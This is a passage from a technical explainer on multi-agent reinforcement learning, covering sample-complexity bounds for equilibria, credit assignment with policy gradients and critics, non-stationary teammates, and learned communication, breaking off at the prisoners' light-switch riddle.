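In an approximate Nash equilibrium, the agents act independently and none can gain more than ε by changing its own policy. Any algorithm that can find a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium in every n-agent game needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. Song, Mei and Bai (2021) cite this lower bound in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, from earlier work by Rubinstein and by Chen, Cheng and Tang.

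The result holds even if the game lasts a single step, each agent has only two actions, and every sample shows the exact payoffs, so long episodes, large action sets and random rewards are not the cause. It rules out a general method for large numbers of agents, but not methods that exploit special structure or look for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### Coarse correlated equilibria escape it

A coarse correlated equilibrium lets agents coordinate through a shared random signal. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. A robot scores 1 for going through alone, 0 for waiting, and −2 for colliding. If a shared coin toss decides which robot goes, each scores 0.5 on average. A robot that committed to going before the toss would collide half the time and average −0.5, and one that committed to waiting would score 0. Neither robot gains by committing in advance, so the coin toss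 is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the robots' actions are not independent. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the weaker condition gives a learner more solutions to aim for.

An agent can find such an equilibrium by learning about its own actions only. The simplest case is a game with one state and one step, which the agents repeat for T rounds. In round t, agent i plays aᵢ(t) and the others play a₋ᵢ(t). Suppose that, at the end, every agent i satisfies the following condition for each of its actions a:

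(1/T) Σₜ rᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ(t)) − (1/T) Σₜ rᵢ(aᵢ(t), a₋ᵢ(t)) ≤ ε

The first term is what the agent would have earned on average if it had played a in every round, and the second is what it did earn. The difference is the agent's regret for not having played a throughout.

If the team picks one of the T rounds at random and every agent repeats its action from that round, each agent's expected payoff is the second term. If one agent instead commits in advance to action a while the others still repeat the chosen round, its expected payoff is the first term. The condition therefore means that no agent can raise its expected payoff by more than ε by committing to one action in advance, which is the definition of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

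Low-regret algorithms for adversarial bandit problems existed long before this work. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of a fixed set of actions and sees only that action's payoff, and the payoffs may change arbitrarily between rounds. For an agent with Aᵢ actions, the number of rounds these algorithms need grows roughly like Aᵢ/ε². The guarantee holds whatever the other agents do, so the agent only has to compare its own actions against the mixture of behaviour the others actually produced. It doesn't have to observe their actions or work out its payoff against each combination of them.

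All the agents learn from the same rounds, so the time needed depends on the agent with the most actions. It also grows with the number of agents, though only logarithmically, because the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once.

### V-learning and Q-FTRL

Games with many states are harder, because the payoff of an action includes the value of the state it leads to, and that value changes as the agents learn. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, extended the argument to such games. In their algorithm, each agent runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state s and time step h, along with an estimate Vₕ(s) of the return from there on. When the agents visit s for the t-th time at step h, each does the following:

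1. Its bandit algorithm for that state and step chooses an action, and the agent sees its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It updates its estimate: Vₕ(s) ← (1 − αₜ) Vₕ(s) + αₜ [ r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bonus ], where αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t). The bonus shrinks with the number of visits, so rarely visited states look more attractive.
3. It passes r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) to the bandit algorithm as the payoff of the chosen action.

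Standard Q-learning over joint actions would store H × S × ∏Aᵢ value estimates. V-learning stores H × S per agent, because it estimates values only for states and uses bandit algorithms to choose actions. The agents do not need to communicate during training. After training, they need one shared random number at the start of each episode so that they all replay policies from the same points in training.

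Jin and colleagues proved that V-learning finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium within H⁵ S max Aᵢ/ε² episodes, where max Aᵢ is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. Song and colleagues independently obtained the same bound. V-learning's bound for a correlated equilibrium has an extra factor of max Aᵢ. This equilibrium is stricter because agents must have no incentive to deviate even after seeing the action that the shared signal assigns to them.

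*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) introduced Q-FTRL, an algorithm that uses a simulator. In each round, at every state and time step, it tests each agent's actions one by one while drawing the other agents' actions from their current policies. This takes A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ tests (ΣAᵢ) per state and step, rather than one for every joint action. Each agent then shifts its policy towards the actions that have done well so far, using Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a rule that prevents it from committing too quickly. The algorithm needs H⁴ S ΣAᵢ/ε² samples in total.

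For ten agents with five actions each, ∏Aᵢ is 9,765,625, ΣAᵢ is 50 and max Aᵢ is 5. Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound of H⁴ S max Aᵢ/ε² samples for finding either kind of equilibrium. When all agents have the same number of actions, Q-FTRL is within a factor of about n of this bound. Chen and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm can close the gap, but the question was still open in November 2026.

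Sample requirements can also grow with the sum of the agents' action counts, rather than the product, when agents have to allow for errors in their simulator. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) studies robust Markov games, in which each agent prepares for the worst environment within some distance of the simulated one. Earlier methods needed samples in proportion to ∏Aᵢ or worse, while the paper's method needs them in proportion to ΣAᵢ. However, its bound has a factor of 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², and it relies on a new definition of which environments count as possible, so the bounds are not directly comparable.

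### Nash equilibria in team games

Agents that share a reward can avoid the exponential lower bound even for Nash equilibria. Their game is a Markov potential game, which means that a single function of the joint policy, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. When the reward is shared, the team's return is the potential.

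Song and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Nash-CA, which improves one agent at a time. It fixes every other agent's policy, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, and trains that agent for about H³ S Aᵢ/ε² episodes. After doing this for each agent in turn, it keeps only the new policy with the largest estimated gain. It stops when no gain exceeds ε/2.

Every accepted change raises the potential, which is at most Φ. The algorithm therefore stops after at most 4Φ/ε rounds and takes about Φ H³ S ΣAᵢ/ε³ episodes in total. The bound contains the sum of the agents' action counts because the agents learn one after another. In a team game Φ is at most H, so the number of episodes grows linearly with the number of agents if S stays fixed. In other potential games Φ can be as large as nH, which makes the growth quadratic.

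| Goal | Experience | Bound, without constants and logarithms | Growth with n if S and each Aᵢ stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, by estimating the whole game | Simulator | S H⁴ ∏Aᵢ / ε² samples | Exponential |
| Nash equilibrium in any game | Any | At least exponential in n | Exponential |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, V-learning | Ordinary play | H⁵ S max Aᵢ / ε² episodes | Logarithmic at most |
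| Coarse correlated equilibrium, Q-FTRL | Simulator | H⁴ S ΣAᵢ / ε² samples | Linear |
| Nash equilibrium in a team game, Nash-CA | Ordinary play | H⁴ S ΣAᵢ / ε³ episodes | Linear |

### A stable policy can be a bad one

The guarantee in the last row does not ensure that a team gets the highest possible reward. In the climbing game, if Nash-CA starts at the equilibrium with a reward of 7, it stops there because neither agent can raise the reward alone, even though a reward of 11 is possible.

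The combination lock is a more extreme case. If at least two dials are wrong, no agent can open the lock by turning only its own dial, so the joint action is a Nash equilibrium with a reward of 0. With ten agents and five settings each, only 40 joint actions have exactly one wrong dial. The other 9,765,585 are all equilibria, and only one of them opens the lock. An algorithm can therefore meet its guarantee after very few samples with a joint action that earns the team a reward of 0.

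Finding the best joint policy can again require a number of samples exponential in the number of agents, because a team with an arbitrary reward table may have to search through Aⁿ entries. Single-agent theory gives the same result. Jin and colleagues quote a lower bound of order H³ S A/ε² episodes for one agent with A actions, and a central controller for a team is one agent with ∏Aᵢ actions.

V-learning shows that finding an equilibrium takes fewer samples than finding a team's best joint outcome. This is therefore consistent with the argument that exploration can be exponentially hard for a team. How much the difference between these goals matters depends on the application. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium has the same value, so finding one is enough. Drivers or traders with separate interests may have no single best outcome to search for. Warehouse robots with a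 shared reward do have one, and the equilibrium they find could instead be a traffic jam that no robot can clear alone.

### Joint states remain in the bounds

All the upper bounds in the table contain S, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For the ten warehouse robots, replacing ∏Aᵢ with max Aᵢ reduces the bound by a factor of almost two million, but there can still be up to 10²⁰ joint states.

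In general, no algorithm can remove the factor S, the number of states, because the lower bound of Chen and colleagues also contains it. That bound holds even when the algorithm has a simulator. The results are most useful where new agents add actions but no states. Traders who all react to the same few market conditions might be an example, provided their own holdings don't matter. In a warehouse, where each new robot adds states, an algorithm has to exploit further structure, such as robots affecting only their neighbours, or use an approximation that covers many states at once.

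### Large state spaces with linear approximation

The best-understood approximation is linear. A known function turns a state and an action into d numbers, called features, and the learner estimates values as weighted sums of these features. If d is small, the learner estimates only a few weights, even if there are infinitely many states.

Early work on Markov games used features of the joint action. To represent an arbitrary game exactly, such features need dimension d = S × ∏Aᵢ, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each agent its own features, which depend only on the state and that agent's action. Qiwen Cui and colleagues proposed the same idea at the same time.

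The algorithm of Wang and colleagues keeps all its past joint policies and replays a random mixture of them to reach a range of states. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first. At each step, the agents learn new policies with a low-regret method, and each fits its value estimates to the collected data by regression. This finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium within

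d⁴ H⁶ n² max Aᵢ⁵ / ε² episodes,

a bound without S and without any exponential term.

The theorem depends on a strong assumption about each agent's expected reward plus the value of the next state. When the other agents follow any policies that pick the action with the highest linear score, this total must be an exact weighted sum of the agent's own features, whatever values the next states have. In the warehouse, a robot's features would have to capture how the other nine affect it under all such policies. The robots' 20 coordinates would hardly be enough, since whether two robots collide is not a weighted sum of their positions. Wang and colleagues could not extend the assumption to all policies, because the game could then have only a small number of non-trivial states.

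Even without an exponential term, the bound can be enormous. With d = 20, ten agents, five actions each, ten steps per episode and ε = 1, the formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ episodes, which would take about 1.6 million years at 10,000 steps per second. But the bound grows much more slowly than the number of joint states. Doubling the team to 20 agents would multiply the bound by 4 if the features stayed the same, or by 64 if their number doubled too, while the number of joint states in the warehouse would grow by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

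Later work has reduced some of these factors. The bound of Cui and colleagues avoided the fifth power of the number of actions, but grew with 1/ε⁴. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) achieved a 1/ε² rate with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. Its bound also has a hidden log S term, which is mild because the logarithm of 100ⁿ grows only linearly with n, but it rules out infinite state spaces. In the same year, Fan and colleagues reached n² d² H⁶/ε² samples using a simulator that can return to any state the learner has already visited.

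Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, extended the approach to robust games. With a simulator, their algorithm needs about d³ H⁹/ε⁴ samples, and they describe it as the first to avoid the curse in robust games with large or infinite state spaces. They also note that without known useful features, each state needs its own entries and d becomes S × max Aᵢ. The bound then grows with the cube of S, the number of joint states.

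All these results apply to features chosen in advance. A deep network learns its features during training, and values are not guaranteed to be linear in them. Wang and colleagues have a second algorithm for more general approximation, but its guarantee covers only deviations within a chosen set of policies. It also requires a bound on the Bellman-Eluder dimension, a measure of how hard exploration is, and a large neural network may not satisfy that bound.

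There may be no single formula for sample complexity with several agents. For one agent, a low value of a general measure of difficulty, the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, is both necessary and sufficient for learning from few samples. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) generalised this measure to several agents under central control and identified conditions that avoid the curse of multiple agents. But the paper's upper and lower bounds leave a gap, and it proved that no reasonable measure of this kind can close it. It traced the difficulty to the fact that finding an equilibrium is statistically as hard as a single-agent problem in which the learner never sees its reward.

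### Few samples can still require enormous computation

Sample complexity measures how much experience an algorithm needs, not how long it takes to process that experience. For two agents with unrelated rewards, the payoff table of a one-step game has only A₁ × A₂ entries to estimate. But computing a Nash equilibrium from the finished table is PPAD-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most researchers doubt that one exists.

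Dec-POMDPs are harder still. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved that solving one with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete even with only two agents. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* that finding an approximate solution is also NEXP-complete. By contrast, a single-agent problem with a fully visible state is solvable in polynomial time.

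This difficulty comes from what the agents cannot see, not from a growing team, since two agents are enough to produce it. An agent's best action depends on what its teammate will do, which depends on observations that only the teammate has. The two policies therefore have to be coordinated across all the histories that either agent might experience.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the required experience grows much more slowly. They adapted R-MAX, an older single-agent algorithm, to use the full state and every agent's action during training. It builds one central model of the environment and assigns the maximum reward to any joint action it has tried too rarely in a state, which encourages the team to try it. Whenever it has enough data on another pair of state and joint action, it evaluates every possible joint policy in the model and switches to the best one. Under some simplifying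 assumptions, such as noise-free observations, it plays nearly optimally in all but a polynomial number of episodes.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of joint states and joint actions, so the bound is still exponential in the number of agents. But it does not grow with the number of joint policies. In the earlier example of two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, the model has to cover only four joint actions per state, however long the episode is. The number of joint policies rises from 16,384 for three-step episodes to about 8.5 × 10³⁷ for six-step episodes, and the algorithm evaluates all of them. This requires no further experience, because the algorithm uses the same model of the environment for every policy, but no computer could finish the calculation for six-step episodes.

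Zhang and colleagues also built a practical version, MARCO, which replaces the exhaustive search with ordinary deep reinforcement learning inside a learned model. A separate set of exploration policies collects data where an ensemble of models disagrees. They tested MARCO on three tasks that require communication. In one, three agents take turns in a room and have to work out, from a single light switch, when everyone has been there. MARCO learned the best policy from about 10,000 real samples, compared with 200,000 for independent Q-learning. In a game where two agents have to tell each other which landmark to approach, it needed 50,000 samples instead of about a million. Training the models took extra computation, and because each task had only two or three agents, the experiments don't show how the reduction in samples changes as a team grows.

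## How other learners blur each agent's learning signal

When agents share a reward, each receives a single number that depends on what everyone did. A robot that moved sensibly may receive a low reward because two teammates collided elsewhere. It can average out this noise over many samples, but it needs more of them when the noise is larger relative to the effect of its own action. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to team size in some tasks and exponentially in others. The teammates also keep learning, so older samples reflect behaviour they have since abandoned.

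### How often one sample points the right way

Many deep learning methods train a policy with a policy gradient, which estimates from sampled play how to change the policy to raise its reward. The simplest version, REINFORCE, makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed. These estimates are right on average, but any one of them can be far off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions before reaching its goal. REINFORCE makes all ten more likely, including any that didn't help. If ten robots each take ten actions and share the reward, REINFORCE credits all 100 actions with the same return.

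Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) showed how severe this problem can be in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, using an example in which N agents each choose 0 or 1, once. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, and every θᵢ starts at 0.5. Their Proposition 1 states that a gradient estimated from one sample points in the right direction with probability proportional to 0.5ᴺ. A direction is right if a small enough step along it raises the expected reward.

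The proof uses a reward of 1 if every agent chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the combination lock again, with two settings per dial. The expected reward is θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_N, so its true gradient for each agent is the product of the other agents' probabilities, or 0.5ᴺ⁻¹. All agents should therefore raise their θ. From one sample with reward R, agent i estimates its gradient as

ĝᵢ = R × [ aᵢ/θᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ) ]

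At θᵢ = 0.5, the bracket is 2 if the agent chose 1 and −2 if it chose 0. But R is 0 unless every agent chose 1, so the estimate for every agent is 2 with probability 0.5ᴺ and 0 otherwise. Its average is 2 × 0.5ᴺ = 0.5ᴺ⁻¹, which matches the true gradient. (The published proof drops a factor of 2, but this does not affect the probability.) With ten agents, an average of one sample in 1,024 points in the right direction. The other 1,023 give a gradient of zero and leave the policies unchanged.

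The proposition states a slightly different reward, which is 1 whenever all agents choose 0 or all choose 1. The proof fails for that reward because, when every θᵢ is 0.5, raising one agent's θ makes "all ones" more likely and "all zeros" less likely by the same amount. The true gradient is zero, so no sample can point in its direction. A rewarded sample would still push the team towards one of the two solutions, and with ten agents one sample in 512 is rewarded. Under either reward, the expected number of samples needed to get a useful one grows exponentially with the number of agents.

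The table uses the reward from the proof.

| Agents | Chance that a sample is useful | True gradient per agent | Variance of one estimate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.063 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000038 | 0.00098 |

Adding agents in this example lowers the variance, because almost every estimate is zero, although people often cite the example to show that variance rises. Learning gets harder because the true gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation of its estimate. The ratio of the two, called the signal-to-noise ratio, equals 1/√(2ᴺ − 1). Averaging m samples multiplies this ratio by √m, so ten agents need a batch of 1,023 samples to raise it to 1.

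The share of samples that point in the right direction can be misleading on its own. Most algorithms subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the agent's own action, from the return. This usually reduces the gradient's variance without changing its average. If the ten agents subtract their average reward of 1/1,024, then 387 of the 1,024 joint actions produce a step in the right direction and 385 a step in the wrong one. But nearly all these steps are tiny and cancel out, so the team still depends on the one rewarded joint action and the signal-to-noise ratio barely changes.

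Lowe and colleagues call their example somewhat artificial, and note that the problem is particularly bad when rewards are sparse.

### When the noise grows only linearly

Suppose the same agents instead receive a reward equal to the number of agents that choose 1. Each agent's true gradient is now 1, regardless of team size. After subtracting the average reward, N/2, each agent's estimate equals 1 plus noise from its teammates' choices, with variance N − 1. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to the size of the true gradient requires averaging nine samples with ten agents and 99 samples with 100 agents.

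Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general result of this kind. They compared two ways of estimating an agent's gradient, both of which use a critic, a value function that serves only to train the policies. A decentralised critic values the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates might do. A centralised critic values the whole joint action. If both critics are exact, the centralised estimate has a higher variance, by at most

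(n − 1) (M B)² / (1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents and γ is the discount factor. M is the largest difference that any one agent's action can make compared with that agent's average behaviour, and B limits how strongly one action can shift the policy's parameters. The excess variance therefore grows at most linearly with the number of agents, provided M and B stay the same. M may not, if a larger team gives each agent more to ruin.

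The proof splits up the advantage of a joint action, which is the amount by which its value exceeds the average under the current policies. It adds the agents' actions one at a time and records how each changes the expected return, given the actions already added:

A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₂ given a₁) + … + Aₙ(aₙ given a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

In the climbing game, two agents that choose at random receive an average reward of −3.44. If the row agent chooses action 1, the expected reward falls to −6.33, a change of −2.89. If its partner then also chooses action 1, the reward rises to 11, a change of 17.33. The two changes add up to 14.44, the advantage of the joint action.

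Each change averages to zero over the possible actions of the agent that causes it, given the earlier choices, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add, with one term per agent. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) builds on this result and concludes that batch sizes have to grow with the number of agents.

This linear bound is compatible with the exponential in Proposition 1 because it limits only the noise, and the number of samples needed also depends on the signal. In the counting task, the signal stays at 1 and the variance grows linearly, so the number of samples does too. In the lock, the variance stays well within the bound, but the reward is so rare that the signal is nearly zero. The exponential comes from the difficulty of finding the reward, which is the same exploration problem as before.

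### Giving credit to the right agent

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward. An older method, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action, such as a warehouse robot staying put. The method needs an extra simulation for each agent, and a good default is not always obvious.

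Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method called COMA. It trains a centralised critic Q and gives agent i the signal

Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ)

The sum is a baseline that averages over the agent's possible actions a′ᵢ, weighted by their probabilities under its policy πᵢ, while holding the teammates' actions fixed. The critic's network takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions, so it does not need a separate output for every joint action.

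With an exact critic, COMA's baseline completely solves the counting task. It subtracts everything the teammates contributed, so every sample gives each agent a gradient of exactly 1. The baseline helps much less with the lock, where an agent among ten gets a non-zero gradient only if the other nine all choose 1, which happens in one sample in 512. The average wait for a non-zero gradient is half as long as without the baseline, but it still doubles with each added agent. The critic also can't be exact about a reward until the team has found it.

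Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each unit saw only its surroundings. The table shows the average percentage of battles won at the end of training. The middle columns give the better of two versions.

| Team | Decentralised critics | Centralised critic without COMA's baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
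| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA's baseline added between four and ten percentage points, but centralising the critic made a larger difference than the baseline did in three of the four battles. No team had more than five agents, and Foerster and colleagues found that difficulty exploring, rather than the critic, kept the method from scaling. COMA has since done badly on the harder maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge.

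Kuba and colleagues proved that with COMA's baseline, their bound on excess variance does not depend on the number of agents. They also derived the baseline with the lowest possible variance. It gives more weight to the values of rare actions, because those actions produce large gradients when chosen. In one example, an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline is 43.7. Using the optimal baseline reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673.

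Kuba and colleagues added a practical version of this baseline to MAPPO, a multi-agent form of the policy-gradient method PPO. On one StarCraft map, the win rate rose from zero to 90%. On a map with 27 agents, the size of the gradient varied about 40% less. The gains on simulated robots were mostly smaller. The baseline also needs a critic that estimates the value of individual actions, whereas standard PPO's critic estimates only the value of states, so neither version in the comparison could use PPO's usual method of estimating advantages.

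Even the optimal baseline cannot remove the noise that arises when an agent's gradient, averaged over its own possible actions, depends on what its teammates do. In the counting task, this average is always 1, so a baseline can remove all the noise. In the lock, the average is 1 if all the teammates choose correctly and 0 otherwise, so this noise remains. COMA has already removed the rest, so a better baseline cannot shorten the wait.

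Another approach is to ignore the rewards of teammates whom the agent cannot affect. In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) consider tasks in which each agent has its own reward and the team tries to maximise the sum. If one agent's action has no influence on a teammate's future rewards, those rewards only add noise to the first agent's gradient. Their method trains a network to predict each agent's return and to learn an attention weight for every other agent's action. When the weight on an agent's action is close to zero, the method leaves the teammate's reward out of that agent's gradient.

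One of Kapoor and colleagues' tasks has 24 agents in three teams of eight. Agents lose reward only for colliding with members of their own team, and the network learned to give almost no attention to the other teams. If every agent contributed equal and independent noise, as in the counting task, ignoring the other teams would cut the number of other agents adding noise to each agent's learning signal from 23 to 7. A version of the method that scales rewards by attention instead of dropping them outperformed all its rivals on six of seven tasks, and only QMIX beat it on the seventh. The gradients also had fewer sudden spikes in variance than those of ordinary MAPPO. But the method helps little when most agents affect each other, which Kapoor and colleagues suspect happened in a simulated traffic junction.

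They estimate that without such a method, gradient variance grows roughly linearly with team size if the errors in the agents' estimated advantages are mostly independent. Their formal upper bound grows with the square of team size because it also allows for errors that all move together.

A teammate's rewards can also be irrelevant to an agent for only part of an episode. If two robots start at opposite ends of the warehouse, nothing one does can affect the other for the first several steps. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) uses a graph of who can affect whom to leave out a teammate's rewards until an agent's action could have affected that teammate. This avoids having to choose between learning from every teammate's rewards and learning only from an agent's own, which tends to be faster in large teams but may lead agents to ignore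 the harm they do to others.

Le and Ta proved that, with N agents, a correct graph reduces the bound on the number of samples by a factor of up to N. The reduction is largest when agents hardly affect each other and disappears when every agent immediately affects every other. With or without the graph, the bound is polynomial in the number of agents. But it only guarantees that the team reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the lock meets that condition from the start. With ten agents, the whole team's gradient at θ = 0.5 has length about 0.006, so an algorithm could stop there without ever opening the lock.

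### Teammates that keep changing

Averaging over more samples works only if the samples describe the same situation, and teammates that are still learning keep changing that situation. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the environment stay the same. As a result, the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold. According to Maisonhaute and colleagues, the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

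An agent's learning target can change a lot when its partner's behavior changes. In the climbing game, the row agent's average reward for action 2 rises from −5.67 to 6 when its partner switches from choosing at random to always choosing action 3.

An agent that learns only from recent experience can follow changes in its teammates' policies if they are gradual. But deep Q-learning depends on experience replay, in which the agent stores its past steps in memory and trains on random batches of them. This stabilises the network and lets the agent use each step many times. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) describe how replay goes wrong when the old steps were recorded while teammates followed different policies.

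Suppose half of the row agent's memory dates from when its partner played at random, and half from after the partner settled on action 3. If the agent tried its actions equally often in both periods, the average reward in memory is 0.17 for action 2 and 3.33 for action 3. The agent will prefer action 3, although action 2 now earns 6 and action 3 only 5. More training on the same memory would reinforce this mistake.

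Earlier projects had kept only a short, recent memory or had switched replay off, so they had to collect more new experience. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues tried two alternatives. One is importance sampling, which weights each stored step by the probability of the teammates' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability of those actions when the step took place. Steps that no longer fit the teammates' behaviour then tend to count for less. This corrects the average when agents see the full state, but the weight multiplies one factor per teammate, so it can vary enormously.

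For example, suppose each teammate used to choose between two actions at random and now chooses one of them 90% of the time. With one teammate, old steps are worth about 61% as much as new ones, by a standard rule of thumb for weighted samples. With nine teammates, they are worth about 1.2% as much, and this value shrinks exponentially as the team grows. The agents can still learn, but they have to replace most of their experience with new steps.

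The other option is to label each stored step with a "fingerprint", such as the training iteration it comes from. The value network takes this label as an extra input, so it can learn that the same action had different values at different stages of training. The label stays small however many teammates there are, since it only has to identify policies that occurred during training. In StarCraft battles, importance sampling helped slightly, while fingerprints helped a lot if the agents' networks had no memory of their own.

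*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists models of the other agents, centralised critics and changes to replay among the existing remedies for non-stationarity.

### What a critic that sees every action can repair

A centralised critic removes one cause of the moving target. If a critic is given only the state and its own robot's move, the probabilities of the next state depend on the teammates' current policies, which change during training. If it is also given the teammates' actions, those probabilities stay the same throughout training. Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG, therefore gives each agent a critic that takes in all agents' actions, so an old step remains a valid example of what that joint action does in that state.

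But a critic must also estimate future rewards, which depend on how the teammates will act from then on. MADDPG therefore uses slowly updated copies of the agents' policies to choose the next actions when it trains the critic. Even so, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that any critic becomes at least partly out of date whenever the policies change.

Lowe and colleagues also argued that a centralised critic reduces the variance of the gradient, because it takes the teammates' actions as input instead of treating them as random. But *On Centralized Critics* proves that, once both have finished learning, a centralised critic gives the same gradient on average as a decentralised one, with equal or higher variance. The proof assumes that both critics base their values on what the agents have observed.

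The paper illustrates this with two agents making breakfast. One chooses cereal or pickles, and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If both agents choose at random, a decentralised critic values cereal at 1.5 every time. A centralised critic values it at 3 when the other agent chose milk and at 0 when it chose vodka. The average is the same, but the centralised critic gives the first agent a noisier training signal.

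The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider critic training and policy training separately. Averaging over the teammates' choices has to happen in one or the other. A decentralised critic does it while learning its values, which takes more samples and gets harder as the teammates change. A centralised critic can learn the value of each combination of choices from a few samples, but this leaves the averaging to the policy updates and causes the excess variance that Kuba and colleagues bounded. A baseline such as COMA's can remove part of that variance.

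Because the average gradient is the same, a centralised critic does not make separate policies better at coordinating. This is why both kinds of agent settled on action 3 in the climbing game. The centralised critic learned that the best pair of actions earns 11, but each agent's update still averaged over its partner's likely actions.

Neither kind of critic consistently does better in experiments. Centralised critics did better in the StarCraft battles with COMA, while *On Centralized Critics* found no large difference on most benchmarks. One exception was a task in which two agents have to open the same door, choosing between one with treasure behind it and one with a tiger. They can first listen for clues. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door straight away, while agents with decentralised critics did better. In another task, two agents had to catch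 a moving target together, and the centralised critic fell behind when the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells.

Many centralised critics use the true state of the environment instead of the agents' observation histories. The state is usually a shorter and simpler input, and these critics did best in most of the StarCraft scenarios the paper tested. But they can push the average gradient in the wrong direction when agents need to gather and remember information, because the critic's values ignore what the agents have observed. The paper recommends giving the critic both the state and the histories if it is unclear what the task requires. This removes the bias in theory but adds still more variance.

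## How communication channels add to the difficulty

Teammates are hard to predict partly because each has seen things the others have not. If agents could tell each other what they see and plan to do, much of this difficulty might disappear. But agents that must also learn what the messages mean have more to explore. Whether a communication channel makes learning harder or easier depends mainly on whether the agents start with a shared language and on what they give up to send messages.

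### Messages as actions and observations

A communication channel adds an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver. Suppose each of ten warehouse robots can send one of two signals along with every move. Each robot has ten combinations of move and signal instead of five moves, so the number of joint actions rises from 9,765,625 to 10 billion. Each robot also receives nine signals, which can arrive in 512 combinations. As with positions, the network grows much more slowly than these counts, because it needs only nine more inputs and, if it chooses the move and the signal separately, two more outputs.

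A communication protocol has a rule for sending messages and a rule for acting on them, and messages are useless until the two rules are compatible. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) illustrates this with a small game. A sender and a receiver each see a random bit, 0 or 1. The sender transmits one bit, and the receiver then chooses action 1 or action 2. Both earn 1 if the sum of the two random bits and the action number is even, and −1 otherwise. Without knowing the sender's random bit, the receiver is right half the time, so the agents earn 0 on average.

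The sender has four possible deterministic rules and the receiver has 16, which makes 64 pairs. Only two always earn 1. In one, a message of 1 means "my bit is 1", and in the other it means "my bit is 0". If the sender uses one meaning and the receiver assumes the other, they always earn −1, which is worse than ignoring the channel.

At the start of training, neither agent has a reason to change, because each earns 0 on average whatever message it sends or response it gives while the other acts at random. As in the climbing game, both agents have to change together, and the problem arises with only two agents.

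### Counting protocols in the switch riddle

A well-known logic puzzle shows how quickly the number of possible protocols can grow. Prisoners sit in separate cells, and each day a warden picks one at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The visitor sees whether the switch is on or off and may change it. He can also announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can communicate only through the switch.

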